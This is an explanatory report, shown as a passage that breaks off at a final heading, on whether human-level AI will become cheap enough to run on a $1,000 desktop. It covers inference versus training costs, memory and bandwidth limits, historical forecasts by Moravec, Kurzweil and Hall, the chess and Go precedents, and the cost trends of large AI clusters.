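# Will human-level AI become cheap enough to run on a $1,000 desktop computer?

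## What the question asks

Human-level AI is a computer system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a competent person can do. Forecasters have argued since at least the 1990s about when it will arrive and what it will cost. One side holds that soon after hardware can support human-level AI at any price, mass production of the same chips will make it cheap enough to run on an ordinary $1,000 desktop. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected the necessary hardware "in cheap machines in the 2020s."

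The other side points out that the strongest AI now runs on clusters, which are groups of processors connected by a fast network and working on one job. They argue that if human-level AI needs a very large cluster, it will never sell at a mass-market price, however many clusters the industry builds.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some comes from people using "run", "affordable" and "human-level" to mean quite different things.

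### Training a model and running it

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models. Such a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the model text, checks how badly it predicted the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the model, also called inference, means using the trained parameters to produce answers.

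Training a model is a much larger job than running it. According to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, training it on about 15 trillion tokens took 1.46 million GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI work.) A single GPU would have needed about 167 years. The finished model runs comfortably on a good laptop.

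Training a model takes far more computation than running it on a desktop. To produce one token, a model needs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion. Training needs about six operations per parameter for each token of text, by the usual rule of thumb. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. The finished model could produce about 45 trillion tokens with the same number of operations, which would take a desktop more than 28,000 years at 50 tokens a second.

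Training also takes more memory, because the machine has to hold every parameter, the pending correction to it, and running averages of its past corrections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total at about four times the memory needed for the parameters alone. For a model with 70 billion parameters at the usual 16 bits each, that is 560 GB instead of 140 GB.

But training a model is a one-time cost. Training Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s (NVIDIA data-centre GPUs). Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Olmo 3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developers published the parameters and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. A desktop can therefore run a system that it could never have trained, so the question is mainly about running human-level AI rather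 than training it.

If a developer keeps a model's parameters private, users can't run it on their own desktops, however cheap hardware becomes. Running costs would also include some of the cost of training if human-level work requires a system that keeps learning on the job, as a new employee does.

### What a machine must supply

Running a model takes arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed, measured in FLOP/s, is the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs each second. Capacity is how many bytes the memory holds, and bandwidth is how many bytes the processor can read from it each second.

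Capacity is the easiest to work out. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 GB. At 16 bits it would take 16 GB. Red Hat (2026) applies the same rule to Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, and gets about 220 GB at 16 bits (three 80 GB GPUs) and about 55 GB at 4 bits (one GPU). The machine also needs working space. A Lenovo sizing guide adds 20% for this, which brings the small model to 4.8 GB at 4 bits. Long conversations need more memory because the machine stores intermediate results for every token so far. For a model of this size, 8,192 tokens add around 1 GB. An ordinary desktop with 16 GB of memory has room for the 4-bit model and these additions.

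According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), memory capacity determines the smallest machine that can hold a model. A computer with too little memory can read parameters from storage as it runs, but very slowly. The paper gives a flash card's read speed as about 4 GB per second, at which the 4 GB model would produce about one token per second.

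That example already brings in bandwidth. To write a token, the processor has to read through the parameters, and for the next token it has to read through them again. For a single user this gives a simple ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

With a bandwidth of 300 GB per second, the 4 GB model can produce at most 75 tokens a second. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model on a card with that bandwidth. At 16 bits per parameter, each token took 62 milliseconds, or about 16 tokens a second, not far from the ceiling of about 21 for a model that size. At 4 bits, with software well suited to the card, each token took 17 milliseconds, or about 58 a second. Two other 4-bit programs took 45 and 59 milliseconds per token, so the speed gained from a smaller model depends on the software.

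The ceiling is a poorer guide to very fast chips. Chen also tested an H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth because it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a costly stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Even after tuning, the H100 needed about 12 milliseconds per token at 16 bits, only modestly better than the cheaper card with the 4-bit model.

Arithmetic speed seldom limits how fast a machine can write an answer to one person, one token at a time. At 12 milliseconds per token, the H100 was doing about 1.3 trillion operations a second, far below its rated speed of 989 trillion. Arithmetic is usually the limit while the machine reads a prompt, because it can work on all the prompt's tokens at once.

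A data centre avoids this waste by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that it reads the parameters once for all of them, but a desktop with one owner mostly can't do this.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The smaller model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them per token. This design reduces the memory bandwidth and arithmetic needed per token, but the machine must still have enough memory to hold the whole model. OpenAI says 16 GB is enough for gpt-oss-20b.

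When a model is too big for one chip, the chips that share it have to exchange small messages constantly as they produce each token. Ma and Patterson point out that for this traffic, the delay on each message matters more than the volume the network can carry. Several cheap desktops with the right total memory are therefore a poor substitute for a cluster.

### Three meanings of "affordable"

In the most literal sense, human-level AI is cheap enough when a person can buy a desktop that runs it for about $1,000. That implies commodity hardware, meaning standard parts that manufacturers make in large numbers and sell to anyone at a market price. It also implies a tolerable speed, since few people would want a desktop that could do human-level work but took a hundred days to do what a person does in one.

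An employer would instead call human-level AI affordable when renting it to do a job costs less than paying a person to do it. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) shows how far this standard is from the $1,000 one. Moravec had written that human-like machines "will make economic sense only when they cost less than humans", which he took to mean about $1,000 for the machine's "brain". Grace could not see why the price had to be that low. A $1,000 brain that lasts a few years and works a 40-hour week costs about $0.16 an hour, and its work would be worth several hundred times as much. She expected someone to build an AI by the time it cost about $1 million at the latest.

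AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from the forecasting project Grace was writing for, does a similar calculation with a wage of $100 an hour. It assumes the machine works day and night, which comes to $2.6 million over three years. A buyer could pay that much upfront and still break even. With only 40 hours of useful work a week, the figure would drop to about $620,000, still hundreds of times the price of the desktop.

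The choice of standard also affects the date. Grace assumed that computing gets ten times cheaper about every four years, so a fall from $1 million to $1,000 would take a bit over a decade. The 2017 page found a slower recent pace, a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, at which the same fall would take 30 to 48 years. Two people who agree on everything about the technology could therefore give dates a generation apart if one compares the cost with a human wage and the other with the price of a desktop computer.

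The loosest standard is met if some large organisation can pay for one copy. A government or a big company might spend tens of millions of dollars, or far more, on a single system if it did something valuable enough. The optimistic forecast starts from this situation, when hardware can support human-level AI "at any price".

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, shows how the answer can differ between versions of the question. It is used here as an example of a large model, not a human-level one. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, price the smallest GPU machine that can hold it, a server with eight H100s, at about $350,000, which no household will pay. The server costs about $21 an hour if its price is spread over two years of continuous use and electricity is added. It can serve about sixteen people at a usable speed, so the cost is roughly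 $1.30 an hour per person. Staff, buildings, profit and idle time would add to this. Yuan and Long are arguing for a rival to the GPU, so they have no reason to understate the GPU's cost. If a human-level system needed a machine of this size, the answer would be a clear yes for a large organisation, very probably yes when compared with a professional's wage, and no for the $1,000 desktop.

### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

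"Human-level" is a nearly fixed threshold. What a competent person can do changes slowly, so a system that meets it this year will still meet it in ten years, running on whatever hardware is cheapest by then. A desktop will always be behind the best AI of the day, because that standard will keep rising as developers with large budgets build systems that fill the largest clusters they can afford.

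Optimists and sceptics often confuse two questions. One is whether a desktop will reach a fixed threshold, human-level AI. The other is whether it will match the moving frontier, the strongest AI at any given time. Suppose a cluster first runs human-level AI in some year, and a desktop runs an equally capable system fifteen years later. The optimist was right about the threshold, and the sceptic is right that the strongest AI still needs a cluster. This report's question is about the threshold. The frontier matters for a related worry, that the desktop system may not be worth much by then because it will compete with whatever the clusters are running.

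Researchers disagree about whether any AI system had reached human level by late 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*. Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher on artificial general intelligence (AGI, the industry's usual name for roughly the same goal), disagrees. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that could do what Goertzel can do would mostly meet the definition at the head of this section, which suggests that he has a more demanding standard in mind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that no generally accepted test exists.

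The forecast's starting point depends on this dispute. If Astra or something like it qualifies, human-level AI already exists at a high price, and the forecast only has to estimate how fast that price will fall. If nothing qualifies yet, the forecast must also estimate how large a computer human-level AI would need, and today's largest models are only a rough guide to that.

The two sides disagree about several things that evidence can test. They differ on how much of a chip's cost mass production can remove, and how much comes from materials and scarce components that volume does not make cheaper. They also interpret past prices differently. Price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar of hardware buys, has improved for decades, but Ma and Patterson report that memory prices surged in 2026. Estimates of how large a machine human-level AI needs vary widely, and so do opinions on how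 far improved software can shrink the AI without losing its human-level abilities. Even if a desktop could do the work, a share of a data-centre machine might cost less, because requests from many people keep that machine busy day and night.

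## The case that human-level AI will become cheap

Optimists argue that human-level AI will become cheap even if, at first, only a laboratory or a government can afford the hardware to run it. Many people and firms would want the same hardware, because the AI could do work for which they now pay wages. Their spending would fund new factories, attract competing manufacturers and justify designing chips specifically to run the AI, all of which would lower the price. Since the AI would need no more computing than it did at the start, the price would eventually fall to that of an ordinary desktop.

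### How demand would lower the price

Mass production lowers the price because a chip has two kinds of cost. A manufacturer pays for the design and the production line once, and for materials and labour on every chip. If F is the one-time cost, c the cost of each further chip and n the number of chips sold, then

average cost per chip = F ÷ n + c

Suppose F is $500 million and c is $200. A manufacturer that sells 1,000 chips has to charge about $500,000 for each to break even, while one that sells 10 million has to charge $250. A chip can therefore be expensive simply because few people have bought it.

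Software gains even more from volume, because copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Moravec expected robot makers to train their systems at the factory, on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into large numbers of robots.

Volume can't push the price of a chip below c, though. To go lower, engineers have to get more computing out of each dollar's worth of silicon, which they have done for decades by making transistors smaller. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Forecasters use "Moore's law" loosely to mean the accompanying fall in the price of computing. Their argument depends on this fall at least as much as on mass production.

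Demand also pays for the research. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that miniaturization would soon end. Manufacturers then found better light sources, insulators and materials, some of which had been in laboratories for years. "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way," he wrote. By 1996 the worry was that a new chip factory would soon cost a billion dollars. Moravec took that as a sign of a huge, competitive market, because a cheaper factory could make the same chips, but fewer of them and at a higher cost per chip.

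Someone still has to buy the machines while they are expensive, and J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who also wrote about AI, thought companies would. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall (2006) wrote that a good decision-maker would be worth at least a million dollars to a corporation. He therefore expected human-level AI to appear first in corporate management, with the military the next most likely place. He put the necessary computing power at between 10 and 10,000 teraops (trillion operations per second) and calculated what two budgets would buy.

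| Year | Teraops for $1,000 | Teraops for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

By these figures, a household can buy as much computing power for $1,000 as a company could buy for $1 million ten years earlier. Hall concluded that a company could already afford enough hardware in 2006, if matching the brain took only the low end of his range of computing power, but that it lacked the program.

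In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, he predicted that AIs would attract more investment as they began to cross the human range of ability, and he expected the buyers' money to speed up their development. In an interview, MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil argued that competition has a similar effect. Whenever someone builds a slightly more intelligent machine, he said, it takes over the market, and the process doesn't depend on a central decision because tens of thousands of projects are under way.

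The first large drop in price may not need a mass market. One participant in the online debates about these forecasts estimated that, given the software, existing technology could supply hardware comparable to a human brain for under $1 million per AI in an order of a hundred. A single large company could place such an order. The same person expected the price to fall below $100,000 very soon, if it hadn't already.

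Strong demand can also raise prices for a while, as it did for computer memory in 2026. The optimists' argument is about prices after manufacturers have had years to expand production.

### What the forecasters predicted

Forecasts that human-level AI will become cheap go back at least to 1985, when Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a timetable for the field. According to the summary in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he expected the hardware for human-level AI in specific fields to cost about $100,000 in 2005. A later stage of his timetable has 10,000 machines, each equivalent to a human brain, costing $100 million in total, or $10,000 each.

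Moravec's forecast is more detailed. By comparing the retina with robot vision programs, he estimated that matching the brain's performance would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 100 teraops. The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. He expected their successors to have more than enough power within a decade. But he didn't think anyone would use them to imitate a person, because millions of people were available and supercomputers could do scientific calculations that nothing else could. He thought AI had to wait until the machine's "brain" cost about $1,000, a figure that other forecasters dispute.

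Moravec expected that to happen in the 2020s, with enough power in home computers before 2030. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), a personal computer of 1997 provided a little over 100 MIPS, so it had to become about a million times faster at the same price. That takes twenty doublings, which would last until 2017 at the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, one a year, or until 2027 at the 1980s pace of one every eighteen months.

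Moravec's history also describes how a fixed amount of computing became cheap. From about 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at roughly 1 MIPS while their price fell. In the mid-1960s researchers used $10 million supercomputers. By the early 1980s they had $100,000 minicomputers, by the late 1980s $10,000 workstations, and in 1990 a low-end personal computer offered 1 MIPS for $1,000. The price fell ten-thousandfold in about 25 years, or roughly tenfold every six years, which is slower than Moravec's forecast requires.

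Kurzweil used a much larger figure for the brain, 20 million billion calculations per second, or 20,000 teraops. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he gave two dates for when a $1,000 computer would reach that speed, about 2020 in one passage and about 2023 in another. The 2023 date comes from a curve he fitted to twentieth-century computers. According to that curve, a $1,000 computer in 2020 would reach only about 6% of his brain figure.

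Behind the curve is a simple model of how computing improves, in which spending has an explicit role. Let V be the computing that a dollar buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. Kurzweil's assumptions amount to

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂NV

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. More knowledge makes computers better, and the more computing people buy, the faster they gain knowledge. If spending stays constant, V grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If spending also grows exponentially, the doublings come faster and faster. Kurzweil saw this in his data, where the doubling time fell from three years in the early twentieth century to about one year in the 1990s.

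The model is a reason for optimists to expect that a rush to buy AI would make prices fall faster, but its two assumptions are strong. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the same spending produces less and less new knowledge, and the acceleration can disappear. Kurzweil expected any one technology to run into such limits. He thought conventional chips would do so by 2019 and a new approach, such as three-dimensional circuits, would then replace them, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

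Kurzweil's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an article in *Scientific American*, repeats the 2020 date. He was forecasting the price of processing power, which he called "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expected researchers to have largely mastered the software by 2029, when an average personal computer would have the power of 1,000 brains. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing he had forecast, even by his own data.

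Kurzweil wrote that an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move his predicted date by only a few years. This is one of the optimists' best arguments, but it depends on how fast prices fall. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a thousandfold error shifts the date by ten years. At the slower pace that AI Impacts reported in 2017, it shifts the date by 30 years or more.

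Hall, who was once president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, made the boldest version of this case. In *Early Retirement* (2009), a post on the institute's blog, he wrote that the cost of a human-level AI would decline "at Moore's Law rates" once one existed. Even if an AI cost a million dollars in 2020, it would cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, "give or take a decade". He presented this as his summary of a workshop session with the roboticist James Albus and the economist Robin Hanson.

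Hall's post is undated, but the Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* places it in March 2009. Hall wrote it around the middle of the month, since he said the workshop had taken place the week before, at a conference that ran from 6 to 9 March (Goertzel 2009, *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*).

Hall's claim was about how fast the price would fall after 2020. He introduced the million dollars with "even if" and "say", so he was not really predicting that price. A thousandfold fall every ten years means the price halves every year. His 2007 book, *Beyond AI*, used a slower rate, with computers at a given price becoming about 316 times more powerful per decade, which is also the pace Grace assumed. At this rate the million-dollar AI of 2020 would cost about $3,200 in 2030 and $10 in 2040. That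 hardly changes his conclusion, because the difference is within the ten-year margin he allowed himself.

Hall's own estimate of the starting price was much lower. In a follow-up post, *Early retirement — how soon?*, he guessed that human-level thought needs 10 to 100 teraops. The cheapest hardware at the time was a system built around NVIDIA's Tesla processors, at about $2,500 per teraop, so a human-level machine would cost $25,000 to $250,000. He expected the price to fall to a few hundred dollars, or a few thousand at most, by 2020.

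These forecasts are mainly about arithmetic speed, but Moravec also estimated memory. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between its nerve cells), which gives 100 terabytes. An ordinary desktop with 16 GB of memory has about one six-thousandth of that. The memory requirement didn't worry Moravec, because the ratio of memory to speed in computers had stayed about the same throughout their history. But if memory became cheaper more slowly than arithmetic, a machine could reach the forecast speed and still not have enough memory to hold the AI.

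### Chips built for the algorithm

Hall favoured the lower of the two prices in his follow-up post because he thought that once researchers know the algorithms for AI, "the hardware will change to match", just as graphics processors suit graphics.

A general-purpose processor can run any program, but this flexibility requires it to use much of its area and energy to fetch and interpret instructions and determine which comes next. Drawing a three-dimensional scene takes the same few calculations for millions of points, so a graphics chip can use far more of its area for arithmetic and do many calculations at once. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, also repeat a few simple operations an enormous number of times.

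Estimates of the saving vary a lot. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine needs about ten times the resources of a specialised one. His own example, Deep Blue, suggests that the ratio can be much higher. The IBM machine, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, while its general-purpose processors could do only about 1,000 MIPS. Kurzweil assumed that neural-network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, especially on partly analogue circuits. He equated this with about six years of ordinary progress.

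Advances in graphics chips soon supported part of Hall's premise. His 2007 book had predicted that $1,000 would buy a machine of about 30 teraops, his reading of Moravec's estimate, in around 2020. Two years later, in *HEPP*, a post on "human equivalent processing power", he admitted that he had not anticipated the advance in GPUs. A card with a couple of teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) cost roughly $500. At that price, the cards for a machine on Moravec's scale would cost about $8,000, and Hall thought a hobbyist could now build one. His other price, $2,500 per teraop, was ten times the card's price per teraop, but it was for a different product and included the rest of the system.

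The GPU also shows how a mass market can pay for AI hardware before there is much demand for AI. Video-game players bought the cards in large numbers, and researchers then found that they suited neural networks. At first, researchers adopted algorithms that ran well on hardware they could already buy, which is not quite the order Hall had in mind. Chips designed for neural networks came later. *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), an investor's blog post, describes a shift from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to chips optimised for neural networks. By 2021 Google had its own such chips, called TPUs, and scores of new companies were working on others.

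A manufacturer can move from a general-purpose chip to a specialised one only once, so specialisation doesn't keep lowering the price. For today's neural networks, the price of a 2026 AI chip already includes much of that saving. A chip designed just for running models, as Yuan and Long propose, may save more. Moravec pointed out that if the task changes, a general-purpose machine needs only a new program, while the owner of a specialised machine has to replace it. A manufacturer that builds one algorithm into its chips therefore takes the risk that researchers will soon find a better one.

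### Chess and Go

The optimists' best-known precedents are chess and Go. In both games, a program first beat the strongest humans on hardware that no ordinary player could buy, and programs at least as strong now run on home computers.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in May 1997. Moravec described it as 256 chess chips controlled by a "32 processor mini-supercomputer", while its designers later reported 480 chips and 30 processors. It examined 200 million chess positions a second. IBM never put the machine on sale, so it has no market price.

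In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, lost a match 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a PC with two Intel processors. Three years later Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC smartphone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Stockfish, a free program, now runs on an ordinary phone and plays far better than any human.

The number of positions each machine examined per second gives a rough way to separate the effects of better hardware and better software. By Moravec's count, chess programs on general-purpose computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. A 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 could therefore examine about 6,000 positions a second, or 1/32,000 of Deep Blue's rate. Deep Fritz, running on a PC in 2006, examined about 8 million a second, 1,300 times as many as the 1997 PC. Faster processors account for most of that increase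 and more efficient code for the rest. Deep Fritz was still 25 times slower than Deep Blue, but it made up the difference by selecting moves to examine better and judging positions more accurately.

The phone's chess strength came almost entirely from better software. Pocket Fritz examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, only about three times as many as the 1997 PC and about 1/10,000 as many as Deep Blue. If it played as well as Deep Blue, better software made up for the entire 10,000-fold difference in speed. It may not have been quite that good, since it played only ten games in Buenos Aires, against opponents much weaker than Kasparov.

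The same change happened faster in Go. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. DeepMind reported in *Nature* that the large version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. At an assumed $3,000 per GPU, the GPUs alone would have cost about half a million dollars. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016 ran on 48 of Google's TPUs. In October 2017 DeepMind described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which ran on four TPUs in a single machine and beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0.

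This was mostly an improvement in software. Nineteen months is far too short for chips to become twelve times cheaper at the usual pace, and the new program was also much stronger. The main change was a better neural network, which learned by playing against itself and needed less search to find a good move.

Open programs soon followed. Volunteers began training Leela Zero, a public imitation of AlphaGo Zero, in late 2017. In 2018 Facebook published ELF OpenGo, which won all twenty of its games against leading professionals while running on one GPU. Players can now download KataGo, an even stronger program, for free and run it on a gaming PC's graphics card. GPU makers contributed by selling consumers fast enough cards, and most of the remaining reduction since 2015 came from the programs.

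The two games differ in how much they support Hall's forecast. Chess on a PC is a fair example of progress that came mostly from falling hardware prices. Chess on a phone and Go on a single graphics card became possible because researchers found ways to do the same thing with less computation. Optimists can count both kinds of progress, since a buyer only cares about the price of the result, but the speed of progress in Go doesn't show how fast chip prices fall.

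Go also illustrates how a system can take a lot of computation to train but little to run. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, estimates that GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation to train as AlphaGo Zero. That puts AlphaGo Zero's training at about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which would take a GPU running at 100 teraflops about 50 years.

### How far the precedents carry over

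The main weakness of these precedents is that chess and Go are narrow tasks, which require no knowledge of law, chemistry or French. AlphaGo Zero's larger network had roughly 47 million parameters, which take about 0.1 GB at 16 bits each. GPT-3 had 175 billion, which take 350 GB. It was several thousand times larger, though it used only about twice as much computation in training. Memory was never an obstacle to running AlphaGo on a desktop, but it could well be one for human-level AI.

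Programs for narrow tasks are also easier to shrink. A programmer who simplifies a chess program can have the old and new versions play thousands of games overnight and see which wins. No similar test covers nearly all the intellectual work a competent person can do. A smaller general model may do as well as the larger one on the tasks its developers check, but fail at one they didn't think of.

The optimists reply that the first version of anything is wasteful. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before". DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and had little reason to economise on processors until it had won. Language models offer some support for this view. In 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b, which is much more capable than GPT-3 and needs only 16 GB of memory. Neither model is human-level AI, but both are general systems, unlike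 AlphaGo, so this reduction in hardware requirements is closer to the one the optimists need.

They can also question whether general intelligence needs so much memory. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a post on an AI research forum, argues that the brain, despite its 100 trillion synapses, holds no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 GB, a small fraction of Moravec's 100 terabytes and little enough to fit on an ordinary desktop.

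A commenter on the same post objected that the machine would still have to read its memory fast enough. The commenter calculated that running a model with 100 trillion synapses takes about 100 trillion bytes of memory bandwidth per second, while an RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2022, supplies about 1 trillion, so the model would need about a hundred cards. But if the low estimate of learned information is right, and a program can work directly with those 12.5 GB, one card could hold the data and read it all about 80 times a second.

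## The case that very large clusters never reach mass-market prices

Sceptics accept that mass production makes each chip cheaper. They argue that a very large cluster would still be too expensive for the mass market, because the buyer needs a great many chips, along with a network to connect them, a power supply, cooling and a building.

### Counting the chips

Let N be the number of chips in a cluster, p the price of a chip, s each chip's share of the servers and network, and b its share of the power supply, cooling and building. Then

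price of the cluster = N × (p + s + b)

Mass production lowers the amounts in the brackets but does not change N. Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. For a cluster that size to sell for $1,000, each chip and its share of everything else would have to cost no more than half a cent. Even at $10 each, the chips alone would cost $2 million.

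A large cluster also needs so many chips that its buyer already gets much of the saving from volume. In the earlier example, a chip had a one-time cost of $500 million and a further cost of $200 per copy. A single order of 200,000 chips brings the one-time cost down to $2,500 per chip, and ten such orders bring it down to $250. Even without any one-time cost, the chips for one cluster would cost $40 million to make. Manufacturers also get more efficient with practice, which lowers the $200, but it would have to fall 40,000-fold for those chips to cost $1,000 in total.

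All this assumes that the number of chips, N, and the kind of chip are fixed. Engineers can reduce N with a chip that does the work of ten older ones, and programmers can reduce it with an AI that needs less computing. The sceptics' case therefore depends on N staying large, or at least falling very slowly.

### What a cluster costs, part by part

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a cluster's hardware from the price of its chips. It multiplies that price by 1.64 to include the rest of each server, by 1.23 to include the network between servers, and by 0.85 because large customers usually negotiate a discount. The hardware therefore costs about $51,000 for each $30,000 chip. Most owners don't publish what they paid, and the researchers say their estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

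The building and its power supply cost extra. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can use, and the largest in 2026 are about one gigawatt (GW). Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimates the cost at about $35 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein priced NVIDIA's GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 GPUs, at $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. That is about $47,000 of hardware and $35,000 of infrastructure per GPU.

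Other estimates are higher than Bernstein's $35 billion. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. If Bernstein's split for one rack holds for the whole site, its total consists of about $20 billion for hardware and $15 billion for everything else, so the two estimates differ mainly on hardware. NVIDIA puts the total at $50 billion to $60 billion.

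In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spreading the purchase price over the life of the equipment and adding the running costs gives a total of about $8.5 billion a year, 60% of it for servers. Epoch AI's model assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the servers run at 71% of capacity, so electricity costs roughly $590 million a year, or 7% of the total.

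Very large clusters and home computers both use ordinary central processors and flash storage, and NVIDIA's gaming cards contain processors similar to those in its data-centre chips. But home computers don't need switches that let 72 GPUs work as one, optical links between thousands of servers, an electrical substation or a liquid-cooling plant. Consumer demand therefore does little to make these parts cheaper.

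High-bandwidth memory is the most important AI chip component with no consumer equivalent. Gaming cards use a cheaper kind of memory. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Much of the price of an AI chip therefore depends on a product that PC and phone buyers don't help pay for.

An optimist can reply that most of these costs come from the cluster's size. A desktop buyer already has a house to put the machine in, and a single machine doesn't need a network connecting it to thousands of others. If a later chip could run the AI alone, its owner would avoid these costs. The breakdown shows that a cluster would be expensive even if its chips were cheap, but not that human-level AI needs a cluster.

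### The largest machines keep getting more expensive

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's total capacity. Among machines that ranked in the top ten when they started up, computing speed grew 2.5-fold each year, the number of chips 1.6-fold, the hardware cost 1.9-fold and the power requirement 2.0-fold. The table compares the leading machines of 2019 and 2025 with the researchers' projection for 2030 if these trends continue.

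| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend continued to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 9,000 MW |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²² |

(A footnote in the paper gives ten times this speed for Summit. The lower figure fits Summit's chip count and the paper's statement that Colossus was over 50 times as fast.)

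Since cost grew faster than the number of chips, the hardware cost per chip rose by nearly 20% a year after inflation. But each new chip was much faster than the one it replaced, so a dollar bought about 30% more computing every year. The owners used that gain, along with more spending, to build bigger machines rather than to buy the same machine for less.

Growth has been even faster since then. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment. Epoch usually adds 20% for cooling and other losses at Amazon's sites, which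 would bring the total to about 1,240 MW, four times what Colossus needed twenty months earlier. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with 2,263 MW of computing equipment for 2028. At $44 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $100 billion.

These numbers are strong evidence that the most powerful AI machine of the day will not be a desktop. They are much weaker evidence about the price of running one human-level AI, because companies don't build such sites to run a single copy of a model. Epoch notes that a site can run many jobs in parallel. Pilz and colleagues found that even the largest training runs consistently required only about a tenth of the speed of the largest company-owned supercomputers.

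Power would be a problem even if the chips were free. An ordinary American wall socket supplies less than 2 kilowatts, while Colossus needs 300,000. Each year, the leading machines did 1.34 times as much computing per watt as the year before. At that rate, a machine as fast as Colossus could run on 1 kilowatt in about 43 years. Even if a human-level AI needed only a thousandth of that speed, it would be about 19 years before it could run on 1 kilowatt.

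### Who has made the argument

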